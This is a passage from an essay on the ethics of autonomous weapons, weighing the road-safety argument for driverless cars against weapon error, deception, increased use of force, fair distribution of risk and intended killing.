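Nobody seems to have deceived this drone, which failed to get round a building on the way to its target. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026) reports that Ukraine, too, has used autonomous drones, against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that its former defence minister says they killed no civilians. These reports don't give the number of attacks, so we can't calculate an error rate from them.

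### One mistake across a whole fleet

Identical weapons share their software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, whereas Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. He advises armies to consider how much damage all weapons of one type could do together before anyone corrected the fault.

An average can hide this danger. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks a day, and its soldiers, erring independently, attack the wrong target 1 time in 100. They make about 10 mistakes a day and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose autonomous weapons would make no mistakes except on 1 day in 200, when some unusual condition would make every weapon attack the wrong target. The weapons would average 5 mistakes a day, half as many as the soldiers, but would make 1,000 mistakes in a single day.

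Testing might not reveal the flaw. The weapons have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through their first 100 days, or 100,000 attacks, without an error. Under the zero-failure rule, that record would show an error rate below 3 in 100,000 only if every attack were an independent trial, and here there would be only 100 independent trials, one for each day. An enemy who discovered the unusual condition could also try to produce it every day until the army found the flaw.

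The harm a shared flaw does depends on how long each weapon can search and how many targets it can attack before somebody stops it. Scharre compares weapons that might all use the same faulty software to find radars. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it has little chance to find anything else. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one object. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong things until it had fired them all.

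Something similar happened on a small scale during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado that the system had misidentified as a missile. The next day, another battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in training. Scharre thinks it entirely possible that the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would have arisen again, and that a Patriot with no crew to stop it could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

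A fleet of driverless cars has the same weakness. If the software misjudges an unusual kind of trailer, every car in the city may make the same mistake. But the company can order its cars to stop, correct the software and test it before they drive again, and in the meantime people can take a bus. An army may have no working link to weapons already in the air. If it grounds the rest, its own troops may lose their protection mid-battle, which gives the enemy another reason to look for the flaw.

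Scharre draws a similar contrast between war and the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost almost 10 per cent in a few minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with measures such as automatic "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no regulator can make both sides in a war stop.

People sometimes make the same mistake together, since one wrong entry on a target list can mislead every pilot who receives it. An army can also reduce the risk of a common failure by making its weapons less alike. Ukraine uses dozens of guidance systems from different makers, and a trick that fools one may not fool another. But this variety makes good results from one system weak evidence about the rest.

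### Hostile road users and deceived soldiers

Self-driving cars also face sabotage. In San Francisco, protesters found that they could disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. They deliberately exploited an input that the car could not handle, so the difference between roads and battlefields is one of degree.

The difference is still large. The protesters were few, and they wanted the cars to stop, which is what a car should do when it is confused. A stationary taxi may block an ambulance, but it is much less dangerous than one that drives into a crowd. If a hostile state managed to send false software to an entire fleet, the cars' good safety record would be no more reassuring than a weapon's.

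A weapon can also respond safely to confusion by holding fire. An army could require this whenever the software is uncertain, and many kinds of deception would then protect the enemy without endangering civilians. But the enemy could also stop the weapon from firing as easily as the protesters stopped the taxis. How readily an army would accept this drawback probably depends on how the war is going.

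The other reply is that enemies have always deceived human soldiers too. CSIS says decoys in Ukraine confuse human operators as well as software, and the crew in Devitt's example trust a false video feed because it has been accurate before. Software also doesn't get tired, and it may detect a heat pattern that a soldier would miss.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Premise 3 fails only if the machine no longer makes fewer errors than people when both face deception. People do have one advantage, because they can use knowledge unrelated to the sensor. Scharre gives the example of a radio order to attack friendly forces, which a soldier would probably dismiss as a trick. A machine could check for that trick if its designers had thought of it.

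The fairest test would be to give an opposing team time and money to fool both the weapon and experienced crews, then count the wrong attacks by each. No such comparison appears to have been published, so premise 3 remains unproven for weapons that face a determined enemy.

### Whether everyone wants fighters to be recognisable

Dombrovszki anticipates the objection that war is a hostile environment. He grants in a footnote that camouflage, mimicry and unpredictable behaviour are common on a battlefield, but argues that they do not affect the distinction between combatants and civilians, because "everyone is interested in the clear-cut differentiation in this particular case".

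In a war between regular armies, this is at least plausible. Civilians want to be spared, the defender wants them to survive, and the attacker doesn't want to waste ammunition on them. Soldiers in uniform can expect to be treated as prisoners of war if they surrender. These shared interests are one reason the law forbids soldiers to pose as civilians in order to attack.

Guerrillas have the opposite interest, because they often survive by looking like civilians. Even if all sides would be better off with recognisable fighters, each fighter is safer if he can't be recognised.

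Scharre described one such case from Afghanistan, which Devitt retells. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. She was useful to them because she looked like an ordinary child. The soldiers did not shoot her, but Scharre thinks an autonomous weapon might have, and that this might have been legal. Better recognition would not have protected her, because the weapon would have been attacking her for what she was actually doing.

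Dombrovszki could answer that ethical theories have to assume people generally follow the rules, since otherwise no rule would be worth proposing. That assumption is reasonable for deciding what the law should be, but poor for predicting how often a weapon will be wrong, because an engineer making that prediction has to consider what fighters will actually do. He also mentions transponders as a way to help weapons recognise legitimate targets. But if civilians carried devices that signalled weapons not to attack, guerrillas would try to obtain them.

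Even civilians may want to fool a weapon when correct identification would make their property a target. Residents of Zaporizhzhia now put plastic covers beside their propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition, according to Spider's Web.

A weapon that reliably spared civilians would give enemy fighters more reason to look like civilians. If they responded by abandoning uniforms, the weapon's good record would no longer apply to the conditions it faced. Safer cars may also tempt some pedestrians to step into the road, but those pedestrians still want the cars to see them.

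## Safer per use, but used more often

Even if an autonomous weapon kept its low error rate in battle, it could kill more civilians than human soldiers would have, because the army using it might attack more often. Premise 4 is that use does not grow enough to cancel the safety gain. A short formula gives the growth needed to cancel it, whether use is measured in miles driven or in military engagements.

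### The break-even formula

Total harm equals harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. If a machine cuts harm per use by a fraction f, each use does 1 − f times as much harm as before. If use then grows by a factor of g, total harm is (1 − f) × g times its old level. The gain is gone when that product reaches 1, which happens when

g = 1/(1 − f)

| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
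|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Extra use easily cancels a small improvement in safety but rarely a large one. The 14 per cent rise in travel that Sparrow and Howard mention would only reduce an 80 per cent improvement to 77 per cent. The weapon that Riesen is willing to defend only performs as well as people, so there is no improvement to offset extra use, and every additional attack adds to the total harm.

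The formula includes only the harm the machine does, not any good that comes from the extra use, such as a blind person's trip to see friends or an attack that stops a massacre.

### How many extra miles would cancel Waymo's gain

In its answers to common questions, Waymo understates how much extra travel would cancel its safety gain. It says that because its cars prevent more than 80 per cent of injury crashes, they would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80 per cent before total crashes rose, which it considers unrealistic. If Waymo replaced all human driving and cut the crash rate by 80 per cent, total mileage could grow to five times its current level, an increase of 400 per cent, before crashes returned to their original number. An 80 per cent increase would cancel the gain only if people drove all the extra miles themselves, at the human crash rate.

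Waymo replaces a small share of driving, so it is more useful to compare the miles it adds with the human miles it replaces. Each replaced mile removes 80 per cent of the crashes expected on it, while each added mile brings 20 per cent of the crashes expected on a human mile. The added miles therefore cancel the gain once they exceed four times the miles replaced. In a city where the taxis replaced 1 per cent of human driving, this would happen once total traffic rose by a little over 4 per cent. Waymo's threshold is too low for a city with no human drivers, and it is much too high for the cities where Waymo works now.

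For crashes to rise, Waymo's cars would have to add more than four miles of driving for every mile they replaced, so more than four-fifths of their miles would have to be extra. A taxi that carries someone five miles who would otherwise have driven, then travels three miles empty to its next passenger, adds 0.6 miles for each mile it replaces. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the whole trip is extra. It seems unlikely that extra miles exceed four-fifths of the total for a service that Waymo compares to ordinary ride-hailing, though researchers would have to ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled to be sure. Waymo also cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total mileage. Privately owned ones might increase it, since an owner could send the car home empty to avoid paying for parking.

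### Drivers who take more risks

People may also offset part of a safety gain by driving less carefully. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment, such as seat belts, by taking more risks. He concluded that the rules had therefore not reduced total deaths, because additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. But in a 2003 study of seat belt use across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the federal regulator had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless.

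Peltzman's effect would increase the harm per mile, whereas extra travel increases the number of miles. The effect is a weak objection to driverless taxis because a passenger can't tell the car to drive more aggressively. If pedestrians or other drivers are more careless around Waymo's cars and collide with them, Waymo's crash record already includes those collisions.

A commander has more freedom than a taxi passenger. If he trusts a precise weapon, he may approve an attack in a crowded street that he would have refused with a large bomb. The average attack would then harm more civilians than expected from the weapon's tests, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

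### Three ways to use more force

A safer weapon could lead to more attacks because governments go to war more readily, commanders approve more strikes within a war, or strikes follow one another faster. These increases multiply. A government that fought 25 per cent more wars, with 60 per cent more attacks in each, would carry out twice as many attacks, which would cancel a 50 per cent cut in harm per attack.

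An additional war also causes deaths from other weapons, which the formula leaves out. Whether one accidental war would wipe out all the benefits of robotic weapons, as Wallach claims, depends on its size. If the weapons saved 500 civilians a year, a war that killed 20,000 would cancel 40 years of that benefit, but a border clash that killed 50 would cancel about five weeks of it.

Autonomous weapons have too short a public record to show whether they make governments more willing to fight. Researchers have learnt more from armed drones, which take the pilot out of danger but still require a person to decide on each attack.

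### Whether drones make people readier to fight

In early 2015, Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans would more readily support a war fought with drones (*The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2015). They recruited more than 3,000 people online and gave each one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state for threatening oil shipments or protect a government from violent overthrow.

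For all four purposes, people supported drone strikes more than attacks by ground troops. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones raised support by about as much as the usual gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion in a closely divided country but would not make an unpopular war popular.

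Even this small effect may come from the design of the experiment. People who read that the president has chosen drones may guess that the place is especially dangerous for ground troops, and so imagine a different conflict from people who read about an invasion. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the test in three new experiments, but told people that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support no longer differed between the two, so Walsh, who worked on both studies, was in effect correcting his own earlier result.

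Military officers reacted much more strongly. For Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, 78 staff and students at two US Air Force colleges considered a plan to destroy a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. He told all of them that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that there was a 50 per cent chance the enemy would attack the American force. Only the type of force varied:

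| Force | Officers who would launch the mission | Members of the public who would |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% |
| Piloted bombers | 31% | 52% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% |

The officers' answers fit the fear that drones lower the threshold for using force. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American personnel, while 60 per cent of the ground group thought the mission too risky or too unlikely to succeed. Among the 303 members of the public, the type of force made no significant difference, and many thought the chemical weapons had to be stopped whatever the method.

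Officers approved drone missions about twice as often as bomber missions. If they favored a weapon that much in real crises, it would have to cut the harm per mission by more than half to reduce total harm. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only about 26 officers in each group, and they considered one imaginary crisis in which they advised a superior instead of giving the order. But planners like them choose which options political leaders see, so their preferences may matter more than the public's.

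Presidents seem to take public opinion into account when they choose weapons. Chavez and Gannon (2023) examined American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more technologically advanced forces. This is evidence about how presidents fight, but it doesn't show whether they would have stayed out of some of those conflicts without the technology.

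### More confrontations, but smaller ones

Drones might start more confrontations and still lead to fewer wars, because a government that loses a drone has no pilot's death to avenge. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia virtually ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sent warships and announced sanctions. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones can limit escalation in this way.

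He developed the argument in a book, *The Remote Revolution*, which Alnajar's review summarises as "more but milder conflicts". Alnajar objects that the book never assesses whether the two effects together increase or reduce total violence. Either is possible. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each became a war, there would be 50 per cent more wars. If they doubled the number of confrontations and cut that chance by three-quarters, there would be half as many wars but twice as many confrontations.

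The side that faces the drones may also use force more often. Alnajar reports that officers in one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys were five times more likely to shoot down an unmanned aircraft than an equally threatening one with a crew. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who think of drones as cheap may get into more confrontations.

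### More strikes within a war

According to *How Will Trump Wage War?* in Political Violence at a Glance, American drone strikes rose from about 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500 under President Obama. If total attacks had also grown tenfold, total harm would have risen unless harm per attack fell by at least 90 per cent. But total attacks rose by less than drone strikes did, because some drone strikes replaced attacks by piloted aircraft or soldiers.

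The calculation for taxis also applies to drone strikes. If a drone strike does half as much harm as the attack it replaces, the gain disappears once half of all strikes are added ones, meaning that no one would otherwise have carried out an attack in any form. For 500 strikes, that would be 250. Nobody has shown how many drone strikes were added.

The rise may also have had more to do with the presidents than with the technology. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) used Bush's and Obama's language to measure their attitudes to risk during the war in Afghanistan. The article in Political Violence at a Glance attributes Obama's heavy use of drones to his aversion to risk, and says that Bush was more willing to use piloted aircraft. Without drones, a cautious president might have sent pilots or done nothing, and the drones added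 an attack only if he would have done nothing.

*Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a handbook chapter, concludes that drones make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants. But possessing drones might also reduce the need for attacks. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a country with armed drones may be able to change an enemy's behaviour by threat alone, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Such a threat works only if the enemy believes the country is willing to strike.

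### Faster strikes

The research on drones provides little evidence about speed, because a drone crew still takes time to decide. Suppose human teams can approve 20 attacks a day and autonomous weapons can carry out 100. If there are always more targets, the fivefold increase cancels an 80 per cent cut in harm per attack. If the army has a fixed list of 1,000 targets, it finishes in ten days instead of fifty and the total number of attacks stays the same. But a ceasefire during those fifty days might have spared some of the people on the list or near the targets.

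Faster weapons could also turn a tense encounter into a battle before anyone had time to stop it. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that they would allow violence to break out more quickly. But he argues that a clash between machines would cause less political anger, since a country can accept compensation for lost equipment but not for dead soldiers. This resembles Lin-Greenberg's argument about drones. Bogosian's argument is weaker when the machines kill people, as they would in most of the attacks that matter here.

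### The reply that every military advantage does this

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones against the objection that they might encourage war, arguing that it applies to "any asymmetry in military-technological development whatsoever". Dombrovszki quotes him and extends the argument to autonomous weapons, concluding that anyone who rejects them on these grounds should oppose all new non-medical military technology, including purely defensive weapons. Bogosian argues that the objection would also justify banning body armour and medics.

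This reply concedes most of the objection, since Dombrovszki accepts that earlier advantages could easily have caused a series of unnecessary and unjust wars. Premise 4 is about whether use will grow, and it can be false for autonomous weapons even if it was also false for the cannon.

An opponent can also support banning some military technologies without banning all of them. Body armour probably makes a government only slightly more willing to fight, and it saves many soldiers, so an opponent can accept it and still object to a weapon that would greatly increase the number of attacks. Dombrovszki could fairly demand evidence of how large that increase would be.

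### The reply that remote control already protects soldiers

A drone pilot in Nevada is already as safe as she can be, so replacing her with software can't make an attack safer for her side. Walsh and Schulzke draw this conclusion from their experiment, and they expect autonomous drones to have no further effect on support for war through the fear of casualties. Bogosian likewise argues that if autonomous weapons were banned, governments could still protect their soldiers by controlling machines remotely.

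This is a strong reply for a country that already has reliable drones. But anyone who makes it concedes that removing soldiers from danger may already have lowered the threshold. The reply works less well where an enemy jams the radio link, because a government may then have to choose between using autonomous weapons, sending soldiers and not attacking.

Autonomy can also remove a limit set by labour rather than danger. A reader who replied to Bogosian pointed out that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. An army with 200 trained pilots can fly only so many drones at once. If each drone selected its own targets, the number of attacks would depend on how many drones the army could buy.

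Bogosian's estimate for war as a whole assumes that half of all people killed in war are civilians. If robots replaced every soldier on both sides and civilian deaths per war stayed the same, deaths per war would fall by half, and total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. Bogosian then considers how governments would respond to the lower cost of war, and calculates that total deaths would rise only if governments regarded the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war.

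He thinks total harm could rise or fall, and expects robots to do more harm in foreign interventions than in wars of national security. His total includes soldiers as well as civilians. Counting only civilians would make the result much less favourable to robots, because if they killed as many civilians per war as human soldiers do, any increase in the number of wars would increase civilian deaths.

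### The reply that some wars should be easier to start

Some wars that governments now avoid may be worth fighting. Walsh and Schulzke mention humanitarian intervention, where a government might stop mass killings if it could do so without losing its own soldiers. An intervention that killed 300 civilians and prevented the murder of 5,000 would add to the harm done by weapons but save lives overall.

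There is some evidence of such a benefit in counterterrorism. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* examined 18 countries. Obtaining armed drones led to about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths from terrorism a year, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. The researchers are more confident that terrorism fell than they are about the size of the drop. Whether the drones saved lives overall also depends on how many civilians they killed.

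Someone who gives this reply accepts that use will grow, which gives up premise 4 as stated, and must instead claim that the additional attacks will prevent more harm than they cause. The record of driverless cars can't support that claim, because its truth depends on which wars governments choose to fight, and drones also raise support for wars that aren't humanitarian. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiment, support was higher with drones than with ground troops both for stopping mass killings and for protecting a government from its internal opponents.

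## Who bears the risk

An intervention that kills 300 civilians and saves 5,000 usually kills different people from the ones it saves. Autonomous weapons may likewise put some people in more danger than before so that others can be safer, even if premises 1 to 4 are true and the weapons reduce total deaths. Premise 5 says that nothing else of moral weight is lost, and its first part is about who bears the risk.

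### What makes a risk fair

Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid even driving to work. Philosophers therefore look for conditions under which one person may endanger another. The risk is easier to justify if the person exposed to it has consented, benefits from the activity, imposes a similar risk on others (reciprocity) or has a say in the rules.

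Ordinary traffic meets these conditions fairly well. Hardly anyone formally agrees to the risk, but most people travel by road, and nearly everyone buys food that came by lorry. Most adults drive, so they impose much the same risk on others as others impose on them. They can also vote for the politicians who set speed limits. The main exceptions are children and people who never drive, who bear the risk without imposing it.

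Roads were less fair when cars were new. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, imagine a *Wind in the Willows* world in which only Toads have cars, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk, haven't agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the driving. A company that tests driverless cars on public streets is a little like the Toads, because it doesn't ask each pedestrian for permission. But pedestrians may later ride in the cars, and they can press their own government to restrict them. If the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, even pedestrians who never ride in one benefit. The earliest tests are the hardest to justify, because nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer.

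A foreign army that attacks a town imposes risk on much worse terms. The civilians there haven't consented, do nothing comparable to endanger the people who sent the weapon, and have no vote in the attacking country. They may also gain nothing from its victory. The people who accept the risk of cars are mostly those who benefit from them, whereas an army would be accepting a risk to somebody else. Dombrovszki overlooks this difference when he says that most people see the risks of driverless cars as "part of an acceptable trade-off" and that autonomous weapons offer similarly significant benefits to armies.

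Some civilians stand to benefit from the military force that endangers them. An army defending its own towns endangers the same citizens it protects. In 1999, many Albanians in Kosovo might have accepted some danger from NATO's bombs in return for protection from Serbian forces. The balance of risk and benefit is worst for civilians who live under attack from abroad and have nothing to gain from it.

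### Whether lower risk is enough

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could be fair even to enemy civilians, because lower risk is a benefit. They compare an attack by these weapons with an attack by a human army, rather than with peace. Similarly, if a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods, the villagers face a new danger, since the dam may burst. They are still better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

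Simpson and Müller argue that an army may use autonomous weapons only if enemy civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and only if that risk is as low as engineers can feasibly make it. They accept that there may be other objections to the weapons.

They don't think that a lower total is enough. To explain why, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, to which they add the last policy in this table. A government has to protect 20 million people from some danger:

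| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal protection | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protection at a minority's expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal protection | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting the majority by endangering a minority leads to fewer deaths than equal protection, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they would face if nothing were done. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions to protect each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them. Unequal protection passes this test because everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could also make everyone safer by unequal amounts,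 taking the army's own soldiers out of danger and lowering the risk to enemy civilians.

This is a good answer if the army would have attacked anyway. If it attacks only because the weapons keep its soldiers safe, the civilians' risk has risen. The condition also has to hold for each group of civilians as well as on average. If a weapon halved the average risk in a district but often mistook farmers' long tools for rifles, the farmers would be like Lenman's minority, and a single error rate for the whole district would hide the danger to them.

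Because civilians can't consent, Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license the weapons. They expect well-governed states to do this properly and want international organisations to hold the others to account. But even a well-governed state answers to its own voters, some of whom have relatives in its army, and not to the civilians abroad.

### Whether soldiers may fight without risk

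The strongest moral reason for accepting an unequal distribution of risk is the duty that a state owes its soldiers. Strawser gave this duty a name, the principle of unnecessary risk, in his 2010 defence of drones. As Riesen's essay on the Blog of the APA sets it out, the argument is roughly:

1. A state should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death that a just mission doesn't require.
2. In some just missions, a drone can replace a piloted aircraft without a significant loss of capability.
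3. In those missions, the state has a duty to use the drone.

Strawser did not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle. Riesen disagrees, because a remote pilot who is physically safe can still suffer psychological harm and guilt. But if an autonomous weapon were even slightly more dangerous to civilians than a drone, using it would put civilians at greater risk to spare the pilot distress. Riesen avoids this result by requiring that the weapon perform as well as people do.

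Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, thinks that the safety of the soldiers is itself a problem. His argument, from *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), can be put as follows:

1. Enemy soldiers are often not personally guilty of anything that would justify killing them.
2. Soldiers may kill each other in war because each side puts the other at risk.
3. An army that fights without risk no longer has this justification.
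4. It should therefore use force only as police do, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision.

In Kahn's words, combatants may injure each other "just as long as they stand in a relationship of mutual risk". This creates a paradox, because armies naturally seek safety for their own side but lose their justification for killing when they achieve it. The Danish legal scholar Anders Henriksen and a colleague used Kahn's idea to explain why drones make many people uncomfortable. A main cause is the lack of risk, which also attracts commanders to drones.

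Strawser disagrees with the second step of Kahn's argument. He assumes, with good reason, that a just mission remains just when the people carrying it out are safe. A police marksman who shoots a gunman to save a hostage may be in no danger, and nobody thinks he should put himself at risk first. Kahn could reply that the gunman is guilty, while a conscript may not be. But a conscript who is shelling a village threatens the people in it, whether or not he can hurt the pilot of the drone above him. Simpson and Müller also find the replies to Kahn convincing. Even if Kahn is right, his objection applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous weapons, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

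### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

The British sociologist Martin Shaw is more concerned with civilians. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), he describes a way of fighting that he calls risk-transfer war. His case against it has five steps:

1. Western governments risk losing public support for a war when their soldiers die.
2. They therefore choose methods that keep soldiers safe, such as bombing from high altitude, and leave as much of the ground fighting as possible to local allies.
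3. Planners know that these methods put civilians at more risk than other available methods would.
4. An army must accept some risk to its soldiers in order to spare civilians.
5. This way of fighting therefore falls short of what justice requires, even though nobody aims at civilians.

Shaw takes the fourth step from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer added that there is a limit to the risk soldiers must take, and that civilians have a right only to "due care". Shaw replies that recent Western armies have not come close to that limit. By his rounded estimates, enemy action killed 250 Western soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, while Western forces directly killed 3,500 civilians. In Kosovo the figures were zero and 500. In the first three months of the war in Afghanistan, the enemy killed one American, a CIA officer, while American bombs killed more than a thousand civilians.

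Shaw acknowledges that these civilian death tolls are very small compared with those in Vietnam or the world wars. The figures also don't prove that anyone transferred risk from soldiers to civilians. Better body armour would also lower the ratio of soldiers' deaths to civilians' deaths, without harming any civilians. Proving a transfer requires showing that fewer civilians would have died if soldiers had taken more risk. This isn't always true, since house-to-house fighting can also kill many civilians.

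The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) treats Kosovo as a clear case in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*. NATO's pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, but they couldn't identify targets as accurately from that height. The civilians killed included Albanians, whom NATO had come to protect. McMahan says fewer civilians would have died if NATO had let its own forces run more risk.

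Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised an Israeli military college, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, defended such a choice in 2005, arguing that a state has stronger duties to people under its control, including its soldiers, than to people who are not. McMahan answers with an analogy in which his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her special duty to protect him doesn't give him permission to hurt the bystanders. He adds that if the burden of defending a country is too great for the state to force on its own citizens, it is certainly too great to impose on foreigners.

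### One battle fought in three ways

A hypothetical battle shows where these views conflict. An army fighting a just war has to retake a town of 20,000 civilians. It can send infantry, or autonomous weapons on one of two settings. On the quick setting, the machines fire at anyone who seems to be armed. On the cautious setting, they wait until someone shoots at them, so the enemy destroys more of them. About 200 enemy fighters die in each case.

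| What the army sends | Its own soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total without enemy fighters | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Machines on the quick setting | 5 | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Machines on the cautious setting | 5 | 30 | 35 | 300 |

Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would choose the quick setting over infantry, because 25 fewer people die. Shaw would object that the army had saved 55 soldiers by killing 30 more civilians. Simpson and Müller would also forbid the quick setting, since each civilian's risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.35 per cent. Kasher and Yadlin's argument could allow the quick setting.

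The implications of Strawser's principle depend on what "capability" means. If it means only the ability to take the town, the principle favours the quick setting. If it also includes the ability to spare civilians, the quick setting involves a significant loss of capability, and the principle doesn't require the army to use it. The broader meaning is more plausible, because the narrow one could oblige an army to flatten the town from the air if that were safer for its soldiers.

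The cautious setting removes most of the disagreement. It makes both soldiers and civilians safer than an infantry attack would, so Strawser's principle supports it, and so do Simpson and Müller's conditions if no feasible design would kill fewer civilians. Shaw could still ask whether sending some soldiers with the machines would reduce civilian deaths below 30. Kahn's objection is almost unaffected, because it concerns an army killing the 200 enemy fighters at very little risk to itself.

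### A machine that can hold fire

A machine can be set to act cautiously because it has no life to protect. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, discusses Walzer's example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted a warning before throwing grenades into cellars. The warning gave civilians a chance to come out, but it exposed him to fire from any German soldiers inside. In a modern example that McMahan quotes, Walzer and Avishai Margalit say that soldiers under fire from a rooftop should try to get close enough to find out who is in the building, rather than call for an air strike that may destroy it.

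A machine could shout the warning or approach the building without putting a soldier in danger. This is the best reply to Shaw, because the army would transfer the risk to equipment instead of civilians. Riesen thinks armies could then allow less collateral harm. He also mentions John Canning's proposal for machines that attack weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a civilian who carried a gun for protection would lose only the gun.

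Safety alone doesn't make an attacker careful. NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew too high to be reached, and that height caused them to kill civilians. A robot can get closer than they did, but how long it waits before firing depends on its orders. If it is guarding a patrol, waiting endangers the soldiers behind it. A small drone can circle only until its battery runs down. A remotely operated machine could hold fire for just as long as an autonomous one, as Riesen accepts, unless the enemy jammed its radio link.

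An army that holds fire also loses more equipment. In the invented battle, the cautious setting saves 40 more civilians than the quick one, but the army loses 250 more machines, or about six for each life saved. A well-supplied army might readily accept that loss. An army that is running out of machines will be tempted to switch to the quick setting, and the civilians in the town will have no say.

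## Accidental deaths and intended killing

Even if an autonomous weapon lowers the risk for every civilian and for the soldiers who use it, so that none of them can complain of an unfair share of the risk, it still kills enemy soldiers on purpose. A driverless car doesn't kill anyone on purpose. The second part of premise 5 is that how the killing happens makes no moral difference. Several philosophers think it matters morally if a machine chooses whom to kill, even if the machine never makes a mistake. Others reply that the same reasoning would rule out artillery, mines and driverless cars.

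### Three kinds of death in war

A road death is usually an accident. If a car hits a pedestrian because its driver or its software didn't notice her in time, nobody aimed the car at her. Her death was also of no use to the passengers, who would have completed their trip just as well without it. Deaths in war differ on both points:

| Who dies | Did anyone aim at this person? | Does hitting this person serve a purpose? |
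|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in a road crash | No | No |
| An enemy fighter in a lawful attack | Yes | Yes |
| A civilian whom the attacker mistakes for a fighter | Yes | No, but the attacker thinks it does |
| A civilian near a lawful target | No | No |

A road death resembles a death from misidentification because both usually result from a mistake that better sensors or quicker reactions might have prevented. It also resembles collateral harm because nobody was aiming at the victim. But an attacker may fire a missile knowing it will probably kill the family next door to the target, whereas a driver who expected to hit a particular pedestrian would brake.

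Ordinary traffic has no equivalent to the intended killing of an enemy fighter. A perfect self-driving car would kill nobody, but a perfect autonomous weapon would still kill everyone its users wanted to kill and had the right to kill. The argument from road safety therefore applies at most to a weapon's errors, and it can't show that a machine should carry out intended killings.

The law of war forbids attacks on enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow points out that it may be very hard for a computer to distinguish an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. If a weapon misidentified and killed the unconscious soldier, a count of civilian deaths would not include the error.

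### The doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers distinguish between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, turns this distinction into a test for actions that have both a good effect and a bad one. Such an action is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
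3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

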